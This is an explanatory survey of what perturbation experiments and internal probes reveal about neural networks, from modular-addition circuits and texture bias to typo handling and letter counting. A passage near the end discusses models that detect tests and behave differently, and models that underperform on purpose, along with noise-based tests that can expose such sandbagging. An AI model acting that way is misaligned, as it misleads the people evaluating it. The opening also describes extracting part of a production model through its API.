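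Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models through their ordinary APIs. They found the widths of OpenAI's ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and gpt-3.5-turbo. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole matrix that ada and babbage used to turn hidden states into scores, but only up to symmetries, such as a change of coordinates like the matrix A above. All of these models are now old, and many current APIs return less. The result shows that outputs can establish something exact about a model's internals, although we can't infer which concepts a layer encodes from its width.

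Scores can also separate networks that give the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Clocks do the same with 12, so that 10 + 3 makes 1. The networks placed the numbers around circles, and Zhong and colleagues described two ways of using a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between them, inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. For a candidate answer c, the scores are

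clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighboring numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary clock face, where w is 30°, three sums that all make 11 look like this:

| Sum | Clock score for 11 | Pizza score for 11 |
|---|---|---|
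| 5 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 + 9 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the center and the pizza score is zero for every answer. The trained networks handled this case by combining several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

The answers alone don't distinguish the two algorithms, but an observer who can also see the scores can check whether the scores depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where values near 0 suggest the pizza algorithm and values near 1 suggest the clock algorithm. One of their networks had a value of 0.17, and another, with a different attention mechanism, had a value of 0.85. They concluded that the two networks used different algorithms and supported this with tests that required white-box access.

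Other researchers later disputed the conclusion. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same trained networks and examined all the neurons in one circle together, before the step where each neuron sets negative values to zero. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc. They argue that both networks use the pizza method and that the clock method doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the two differ at a low level but share one method at a more abstract level. In that method, each group of neurons favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one on which the groups agree.

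The different scores show that the networks differed somewhere, but not that they used different algorithms. Researchers who could inspect every weight still disagreed about whether they did. Whichever side is right, networks can learn the same task with different representations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and it learned the task with a representation shaped like the surface of a doughnut.

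### Same behavior, different internals

Two networks can give the same output for every input while computing different values internally. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the task is to multiply by 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 0.1 and 60. For an input of 1, the intermediate value is 2 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, but both output 6.

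Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. If the weights are the matrices W₁ and W₂, then for any invertible matrix Q

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so Q changes the hidden layer without changing the output. So far, this is the same freedom as the matrix A allows, and a linear probe would survive it. But a wide hidden layer has more freedom. It can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that the second layer ignores them or cancels them out. A network could therefore encode a concept that never affects its output, while another network with the same behavior doesn't encode it at all. To show how loose the constraint is, Braun and colleagues took a task about items in a hierarchy and found a perfect solution in which the hidden states of the items,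 plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

They then asked what would force the hidden layer to reflect the task, and found that neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new examples does. In the numerical example, an error of 0.01 in the input becomes an error of 0.06 in the output of both networks, so no input perturbation can distinguish them. But an error of 0.01 in the first weight, with an input of 1, shifts the output by 0.03 in the first network and by 0.6 in the second. Requiring networks to tolerate noisy weights leaves them much less freedom, and their hidden layers then do reflect the task. Testing for this tolerance requires white-box access.

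Linear networks are a special case, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with nonlinear ones. Its networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to copy the skull with conventional gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

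The two networks are very different inside. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so it too can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing single weights in the bred network opens the mouth or closes an eye, while in the copy it distorts the picture in ways that make no sense as changes to a skull. In the terms used here, only the bred network has something close to a single format for the two halves of the face.

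One objection is that the copy might look just as orderly if we examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of coordinates. The copy's picture still became distorted, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. This answers the objection fairly well for the skull and the two other pictures they studied. The implications for large language models, which learn from vast and varied data rather than one picture, are much less clear.

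Their evidence about language models includes an input perturbation experiment on GPT-3, a model from 2020. When asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly output 9 in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it output 10 every time. These answers don't establish Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums, because a single addition routine would produce the same error if the model encoded one of the numbers in the second question incorrectly before adding.

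*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that language models vary in this way. It compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting point. All ten completed sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple with between 91% and 99% accuracy. The researchers used activation patching to find the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer in each run. They copied the heads' outputs from a sentence that repeated the other name, so that John gave the apple, and counted a set as carrying the answer if the model then preferred that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest set the search found had five.

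The arrangement also changed within a single run. The share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. The number of heads depends partly on the threshold, and runs with equal accuracy can assign different probabilities, so a finer behavioral test might have found differences between the runs. But a researcher who knew only the accuracy could not have told whether the model relied on one head or five.

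He and colleagues also built two networks that no finer test of the same kind could tell apart. Each has four units that switch on or off with some randomness. In the first network, signals loop back, and the input reaches the output through all the other units. In the second, signals pass along a chain. The experimenter sets the input, lets the network update twice and reads the output. For every input, each output has exactly the same probability in both networks.

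To state what an experiment can achieve here, He and colleagues use a quantity D*, the information each trial gives, on average, against the closest alternative that would make a claim false. If the experimenter accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, then

average number of trials needed ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D*

No number of trials can establish that the network has loops if the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs, because D* is then zero. The competing networks' outputs match when read after two updates, but a recording at another point can reveal a difference. If the experimenter also records one unit in the middle after the first update, it takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network.

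## What can make a perturbation result mislead?

The last pair of networks was an extreme case because no input could distinguish them. Even when an experiment could distinguish two hypotheses, its result can support the wrong one. The reasons are much the same whether the experimenter changes a letter, a word or a whole instruction.

### Edits that change several things at once

Besides reversing the verdict and shortening the sentence, deleting "not" from "I was not disappointed" changes the number of tokens and leaves a phrase that is probably more common in reviews than the original. If the probability of "yes" falls, any of these changes could be the cause. (Some deletions also leave broken sentences of a kind that models rarely see in training, which is a problem of its own.)

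An experimenter can separate these changes by adding more edits. "I was never disappointed" keeps the original's word count and verdict. "I was very disappointed" keeps the word count but reverses the verdict, while "I was not at all disappointed" adds two words and keeps the verdict. If "yes" becomes unlikely only for the "very" sentence, length can't be the explanation. However, "very" adds emphasis as well as removing the negation, and each new word has its own frequency and tokens. Since every control has side effects, the experimenter needs many pairs of sentences whose side effects differ.

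### Telling a measurement from a fixed answer

An edit that doesn't change the model's output is also easy to misread. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) worked out how many perturbations it takes to establish which inputs a model uses. They studied vision-language models, which accept pictures or video along with text. The model is shown a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed.

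For now, take only two inputs: m, the distance the droplet moves in pixels, and c, the number of millimeters each pixel stands for according to the ruler. The true speed is proportional to m × c. Khanbayov and colleagues consider models whose answers have the form

answer = κ × m^θ₁ × c^θ₂

where κ is a positive constant. They call this a log-linear policy. Each exponent θ measures how strongly the answer depends on one input. An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores the input, and a correct measurement requires both exponents to be 1.

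Suppose the experimenter multiplies m by a₁ and c by a₂. If r is the new answer divided by the old one, then κ, m and c cancel, leaving

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂

For any number of inputs, the same equation is log r = ⟨θ, u⟩, where u lists the logarithms of the multipliers and ⟨θ, u⟩ multiplies matching entries of θ and u and adds the results.

One possible perturbation is to relabel the ruler and leave the droplet's movement alone. If the new labels double c, then u = (0, log 2). Another is to resize the whole frame, ruler included. At double size, the droplet moves twice as many pixels but each pixel stands for half as many millimeters, so u = (log 2, −log 2). Three kinds of model would respond like this:

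| Model | (θ₁, θ₂) | r after relabeling | r after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tracks the droplet but ignores the scale | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Measures correctly | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Separating all three models takes both relabeling and resizing. Relabeling can't distinguish the constant answer from the tracker that ignores the scale, because neither responds. Resizing can distinguish those two, but it can't distinguish the constant answer from a correct measurement, because the droplet's speed doesn't depend on the size of the picture.

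Each perturbation gives one linear equation for the exponents, so finding the exponents for n inputs requires at least n independent perturbations. If the lists u are the rows of a matrix U, then U must have rank n. Multiplying the scale by 100 instead of 2 gives the same equation. With fewer perturbations, the experimenter can still learn about some of the inputs. Relabeling alone determines only θ₂, and resizing alone determines only θ₁ − θ₂.

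Khanbayov and colleagues also proved that log-linear policies are essentially the only ones for which r doesn't depend on the starting values of m and c. For any other policy, the average ratio depends partly on which videos the experimenter chose. Experimenters can check for this by trying several starting values and several sizes of change.

### Blind baselines

A model can also get answers right on a test without using the input under study. Khanbayov and colleagues asked models to read the ruler's scale and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. A third of the trials used the original scale, a third used half of it and a third used double. A model that doesn't use the ruler can be right in at most one of these conditions, so it can score up to 1/3.

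In general, if condition j makes up a share pⱼ of the trials, then

best score for a model that ignores the input = largest pⱼ

This blind baseline doesn't require running the model or assuming a log-linear policy. It does assume that no answer counts as correct in more than one condition, and that the rest of the input doesn't reveal which condition applies. It also depends on which trials the experimenter scores. If trials with the original scale are left out, only two conditions remain and the baseline rises to 1/2.

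A score has to beat the baseline by more than chance would explain. With 243 answers, a model must read the scale correctly at least 41% of the time for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting that it beats 1/3. The answers concerned just 27 video clips, and if answers about the same clip tend to agree, that 41% could rise to about 50%.

### Results on three models

None of the three models that Khanbayov and colleagues tested came near the baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read the scale correctly 0 out of 243 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 out of 240 and Qwen3-VL-30B 0 out of 243. The marks on the ruler were a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) apart, but the models nearly always reported 0.5 or 1.0 mm, which was wrong in every condition.

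A score of zero doesn't mean these models do worse than guessing without reading the input, because the baseline is the score of whichever fixed answer happens to do best. If the marks had been 1 mm apart, a model that always reported 1.0 would have scored 1/3. The researchers had themselves assumed at first that the marks were 1 mm apart, and found the mistake when the speeds they calculated disagreed with the laws of free fall by an average of 40%.

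Only Qwen2.5-VL was tested with all three perturbations that the full problem requires, the third being a change to the frame rate stated in the prompt. Its reported speed changed by a factor of 0.79 on average when the researchers halved the scale, and 0.81 when they doubled it. Solving for θ₂ gives +0.33 for halving and −0.31 for doubling, so no log-linear policy fits. Resizing produced similar factors, 0.91 and 0.81. The model's behavior was closest to a constant answer with some drift, but the theorem can't certify this because it covers only log-linear policies.

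The other two models are harder to classify because Gemini's ratios varied too much between clips and Qwen3-VL's answers fitted different policies on different clips. Even with the scale given in words, no model showed the pattern of a correct measurement, so misreading the ruler can't be the whole explanation. These results come from 27 clips of one kind of event.

### How far does this reach for text?

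The theorem applies to inputs that an experimenter can multiply, such as the price and quantity in a prompt that asks for the total. If the model also has to add a delivery fee, the correct policy is no longer log-linear, because doubling the price then increases the total by a larger percentage for big orders than for small ones.

A perturbation result can mislead if it comes from assuming that each word adds a fixed amount to log P(yes) − log P(no) and solving for those amounts, because a word's effect can depend on the words around it. Deleting "not" should make "yes" less likely for "I was not disappointed" and more likely for "I was not delighted", so no fixed amount for "not" fits both sentences.

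An edit that doesn't change the model's answer can be misleading. If deleting "not" from a review has no effect, the model may be ignoring that word or the whole review. Replacing "disappointed" with "delighted" helps to distinguish these cases, whereas deleting "not" from a hundred more reviews may not. A score can also mislead without a blind baseline, which is the score a model could get without reading the reviews. If 70% of the reviews in a test deserve a "yes", a model can score 70% by always giving that answer.

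### Shape and texture

The best-known dispute over a perturbation result is about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognize objects by shape or by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested the networks on silhouettes and outlines, on which they did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and might have failed simply because such drawings were unfamiliar.

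Geirhos and colleagues therefore made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Their measure was

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The four networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, its score rose to 81%. They concluded that ordinary training gives the network a "texture-based representation".

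The experiment shows which cue determined the answer when shape and texture disagreed, but a network that answered by texture could still have information about shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained probes on the networks' hidden states for these same kinds of pictures. Late in AlexNet, a probe identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. In ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would score 6.25%. The accuracy for shape fell in the final layers, so the networks seem to have discarded some of this information just before the output.

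*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) estimated that shape accounted for about 17% of the dimensions in the last stage of ResNet-50, and texture for about 34%. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues that texture dominates, but it also confirms that shape was present.

The pictures may also have favored texture, because the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object in each one. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as researchers gradually changed white backgrounds back to the originals. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), networks preferred shape on an adapted version of the pictures.

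In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed color by converting the picture to gray. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

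| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by their own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Accuracy therefore falls more after the shuffle partly because the shuffle changes the picture more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no edit removes one cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Their results are good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence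 that it needs shape more than texture.

The way researchers calculate a score can also mislead. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all their usual labels, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures with conflicting cues and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about the textures. Kim and colleagues built a new set of pictures in which each cue is easy to recognize by itself, and they score each cue separately. Together with the background experiment in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), this suggests that an experimenter should check how strong each cue is before testing which one a model prefers.

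### Unstable answers

A model's answer can also depend on details that nobody meant to test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes research in which GPT models, given moral dilemmas, appeared to favor saving more lives and to put people before animals. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the format of prompts but not their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by as much as 76 percentage points. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so comparing two models in a single format could favor either of them.

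Newer measurements show that the effect of answer order differs widely between models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports results for a survey question about attention to politics, with the answer options in the usual order and then reversed. Among people, the reversal cut the share choosing one of the answers by about 4.4 points. The change was about −0.3 points for an OpenAI model, zero for Scout, +0.5 for Qwen and −10.6 for Mistral. An experimenter therefore can't infer from one model's stability that another is stable.

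To check whether an effect is larger than the model's sensitivity to formatting, researchers can repeat the experiment in several formats and compare the effect with the variation between them. Suppose a typo lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.06, but putting the review in single quotation marks lowers it by 0.10. The typo's effect may be real, but it isn't evidence that the model pays special attention to spelling.

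Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of each model and prompt on a set of questions about managing software projects. Total accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points between runs, but individual answers can vary even when the total is steady. A model can score about 90% on every run by always getting the same tenth of the questions wrong, or by having a 90% chance of getting each question right. If it has a 90% chance on each question, a single changed answer after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

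*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

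The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 89% of the time. So a fall like this doesn't by itself show that the variants confused the models. To test that, an experimenter has to compare variants with repeats of the original. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Still, a model that solves a problem once may fail on a close variant, which matters for any claim that the model generalizes.

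### What an outsider cannot see

Someone with black-box access may not see all of the model's input. Khanbayov and colleagues added a system prompt that told their three models to report a fixed speed and a fixed scale, whatever the video showed. All three did so in all 81 trials. The fixed scale was correct in a third of the trials, so each model scored 1/3, far more than without the instruction. A tester who couldn't see the system prompt would have recorded an improvement in models that were ignoring the video.

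Experimenters can reduce this risk by using an API that lets them write the system prompt, though the developer may still add its own text. With open weights, they can control the whole input.

The model may also change. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), a post by a GPT-3 researcher, gives an example involving glitch tokens, which a model rarely or never saw in training and responds to strangely. Early in 2023, the researcher asked the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta to repeat one of these tokens, a string of question marks and hyphens, and it replied with an insult every time. By the end of the year, the same prompt produced the insult in only about 3% of trials. In the rest, the model repeated the string correctly, which the researcher had concluded it could not do. OpenAI had not announced any change to the model, and the researcher never found out the reason.

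ChatGPT stopped mishandling glitch tokens around February 14, 2023. The researcher first assumed that OpenAI had fixed the problem, but later thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched to a model with a different tokenizer, so the same strings were probably no longer single tokens.

If an experimenter tests the original prompts in March and the edited ones in June, a model update in between can look like an effect of the edits. Running both kinds of prompt on the same day, mixed in random order, prevents this. Requesting a dated version of the model and rerunning some old prompts later also helps. Khanbayov and colleagues could identify the exact weights of the two Qwen models they ran themselves, but had no equivalent guarantee for Gemini, which they reached through another company's service.

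A perturbation result can also mislead if the model has memorized the test question. Lin notes that questions from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, appear word for word in web text, so a model may reproduce familiar answers to them. If a model answers the original question from memory and fails after one word changes, the experimenter may blame that word, even though any change would have broken the match with the memorized text. Kelly and colleagues guarded against memorization by writing new questions for their exam and publishing only about a fifth of them. Experimenters can also check for it by making an equally large edit that shouldn't affect the answer.

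Finally, a model may detect a test and respond differently, so the results may not hold in ordinary use. The model normally processes each API call separately, so it can't detect that an experimenter has sent nearly the same prompt 200 times. But a planted typo, a stilted sentence or a demand to answer only "yes" or "no" might reveal the test. Experimenters can reduce this risk by taking prompts from real use, or add a perturbation that varies how much a prompt resembles a test, to measure the effect.

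Neither precaution rules out a model that hides an ability on purpose. Khanbayov and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an input by accident can give the same results as one that ignores it deliberately, and that a larger change of the same kind won't distinguish the two. They cite a different test by Tice and colleagues, which adds random noise to a model's weights and so requires white-box access. Noise usually makes a model perform worse, but it can improve the performance of a model that is underperforming on purpose.

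## What do misspelled and scrambled words show about a model's knowledge of words and letters?

Evidence conflicts on whether language models know a lot about spelling or very little. Some can read badly scrambled text, but many have miscounted the letters in ordinary words. Both findings come from models' answers alone, and researchers have since studied both by looking inside models with open weights.

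### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

Scrambling letters is a severe perturbation because it changes most of the tokens. For example, the model might receive "dpiasnpoited" as fragments unrelated to disappointment.

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could restore 418 sentences containing scrambled words. The sentences came from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. The words were scrambled in several ways. The mildest kept each word's first and last letters in place, and the most severe could move every letter. The score was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

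When every word was fully scrambled, GPT-4 reduced the average distance from the original sentence from about 135 changes to about 5, a reduction of 96%. GPT-3.5-turbo managed 73%. Cao and colleagues also had the models answer 346 questions about scrambled passages, and compared the results with a version in which random letters replaced the real ones:

share kept = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) ÷ (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

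The random letters provide a baseline, since a model may guess some answers correctly without the passage. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit of a readable passage.

People can also read many words with jumbled middles, an effect called typoglycemia. Cao and colleagues found that the first and last letters mattered most for the models, as they do for people. Others took the models' success as a sign that models, like people, use context to work out scrambled words, but Cao and colleagues said they couldn't explain GPT-4's performance, partly because its weights were private.

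The letters of "disappointed" can be arranged in about 60 million ways, so GPT-4 can't have stored an answer for each one. To restore long words like this, it must have had some information about which letters the fragments contained.

But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 recognized the words on sight, because a model restores a sentence one token at a time, and each restored word becomes context for the next. In one example, GPT-4 began its answer to a scrambled math problem by writing out the unscrambled question.

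Training may also matter. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b further on Wikipedia text with some of the words scrambled. The model then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180b, which is about 14 times its size but did not have this training.

### How much does letter order matter?

Scrambled text may be easier to read than it looks. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) asked how much information English loses without letter order. They put the middle letters of every word in alphabetical order, so "form" and "from" both became "form", and "disappointed" became "daeiinoppstd".

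Only 1,372 of the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, became identical to another word in this way. When Sperduti and Moreo sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the number rose to 13,904, still only 1.3%. Context was usually enough to identify the intended word. When they hid the ambiguous word in each sentence and had BERT choose between the candidates, it chose correctly about 97% of the time under both kinds of sorting.

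They then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch: one on normal Wikipedia text, one on text with the middle letters of each word sorted, and one on text with all the letters of each word sorted. On a standard set of language tests, the normal version averaged 0.712, the sorted-middle version 0.675 and the fully sorted version 0.694. With four times as much training, the sorted-middle version reached 0.709. Both sorted versions were much worse than the normal one at judging whether sentences were grammatical, though the normal one also did badly.

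These models didn't need to know anything about letters, because "disappointed" always became "daeiinoppstd" and they could learn the new string like any other word. Good performance on altered text is weak evidence of spelling knowledge if the model has seen the same alterations in training. This can't fully explain GPT-4's results, because Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters at random, but it explains why a model that recovers most of a word's letters, in any order, can usually identify the word.

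### From word pieces to whole words

If a model recognizes a word that has been split into pieces, its hidden states might contain something like the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the model's token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model starts with for each token before any layer has processed it.

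At layer 15, the hidden state for a fragment such as "ts" was closest to the embedding of the whole word, "cats", more than 80% of the time. When Kaplan and colleagues instead added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the hidden state matched the correctly spelled word only about 40% of the time, even at the best layer.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, the researchers copied the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. The model wrote out the full word 64% of the time when the state came from the best layers. For 23% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word.

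They also studied how the whole-word state forms. Attention heads first bring information from the word's earlier pieces to its last one, mostly in the first two or three layers. In some layers, the output of the feedforward block, which processes each token's hidden state separately, resembled the whole word before the hidden state did.

To test whether these outputs mattered, Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked the model for the capitals. It was right 88% of the time. Removing the feedforward outputs that resembled the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, reduced this to 41%, while removing the same number of outputs at random reduced it only to 74%. This is good evidence that at least this model uses these outputs when it processes split words. The evidence for misspelled words is weaker, because the researchers did not run the capitals test on them.

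### Looking for typo correction

A model that handles misspelled words well might have parts that specialize in correcting typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts by having models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan".

A typo usually increases the number of tokens as well as changing the letters. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues compared three versions of each definition: the original, one with a typo ("a youneg swan"), and one with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the typo version. They scored each neuron, a single unit in a feedforward block, by

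typo score = activity with typo − larger of (activity with original, activity with extra tokens)

The researchers labelled the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". They used a similar score, based on how widely each attention head spreads its attention, to label 1.5% of heads "typo heads". They then switched off these neurons and heads and compared the effect with switching off the same number at random. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models, using only definitions each model originally answered correctly.

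| Parts switched off | 2B, no typo | 2B, typo | 27B, no typo | 27B, typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random neurons | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Random heads | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typo heads | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Switching off the typo neurons in the smaller model lowered accuracy even on definitions without a typo, by 0.16, compared with 0.13 on definitions with one. In the larger model, random heads mattered far more than typo heads. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that the typo neurons and heads also do general language processing. They note that their method can't separate neurons that correct a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts. The models tolerate typos, but this experiment gives little reason to think that they have a separate mechanism for handling them.

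In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on context to read scrambled words. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and scrambled long words such as "relationship", keeping the first and last letters in place. They compared the hidden state of the scrambled word's last piece with that of the original word, using a similarity score where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores.

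The similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing context made almost no difference in either case, so the models seem to have recovered the words mainly from the letters, contrary to what the comparison with people had suggested.

But this measurement could miss much of what context contributes. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so words after the scrambled one can't affect its hidden state. Those later words could still help the model answer a question about the whole sentence.

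Wang and colleagues also found that attention to the word's own pieces increased with scrambling, and that certain heads consistently gave these pieces a lot of attention. Part of the increase may be due to tokenization, because the researchers chose words that were a single token before scrambling and several afterwards. They didn't switch the heads off, so it isn't clear whether the models' ability to read scrambled words depends on these heads.

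### Spelling knowledge in token embeddings

Asking a model several kinds of questions about letters can reveal some knowledge of spelling that a single task misses, without any access to the model's internals. In a post on LessWrong, MW and JB describe asking GPT-J, an older open model, whether a word contained a particular letter. It answered "yes" to almost everything, which was little better than guessing. Yet it could often spell the same words, and it named the first letter correctly for about 97% of tokens. A single task is therefore a poor test of the usual explanation for miscounted letters, which was that models don't know how words are spelled because they receive tokens instead of letters.

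Using white-box access, MW and JB found some of this knowledge in the token embeddings. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a linear probe to detect from the embedding alone whether a token began with that letter. The probe that best matched a token's embedding was the one for its first letter about 99% of the time.

Each probe defines a direction in the space of embeddings. When MW and JB added the direction for a different letter to a token's embedding, GPT-J gave the new letter as the first letter in 94% of 300 trials. This rose to 98% after they adjusted for differences in the lengths of the directions. The model often still defined the word correctly. For example, with the direction for D added, it gave D as the first letter of "bit" but defined the word as a unit of information.

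This is evidence that GPT-J causally uses the first-letter direction, but not that the embedding encodes the letter in only one way. When MW and JB removed the direction for the true first letter from the embedding, GPT-J still gave the right letter about 94% of the time, so other information in the embedding must have been enough.

### Miscounted letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested letter counting in twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the model's next token as its answer. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the answers 1, 2 and 3, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%.

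The models scored close to that, and those trained to follow instructions reached about 40%. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. If a model answers "1" for every word, we learn only that its answer doesn't depend on the count. Its hidden states may still encode the count even though its output doesn't change.

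Datta and colleagues found that linear probes on a word's last token read the correct letter count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words whose letters the model went on to miscount. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%. They attributed this to a few late components that suppress the correct answer, and concluded that models often compute the correct count but fail to output it.

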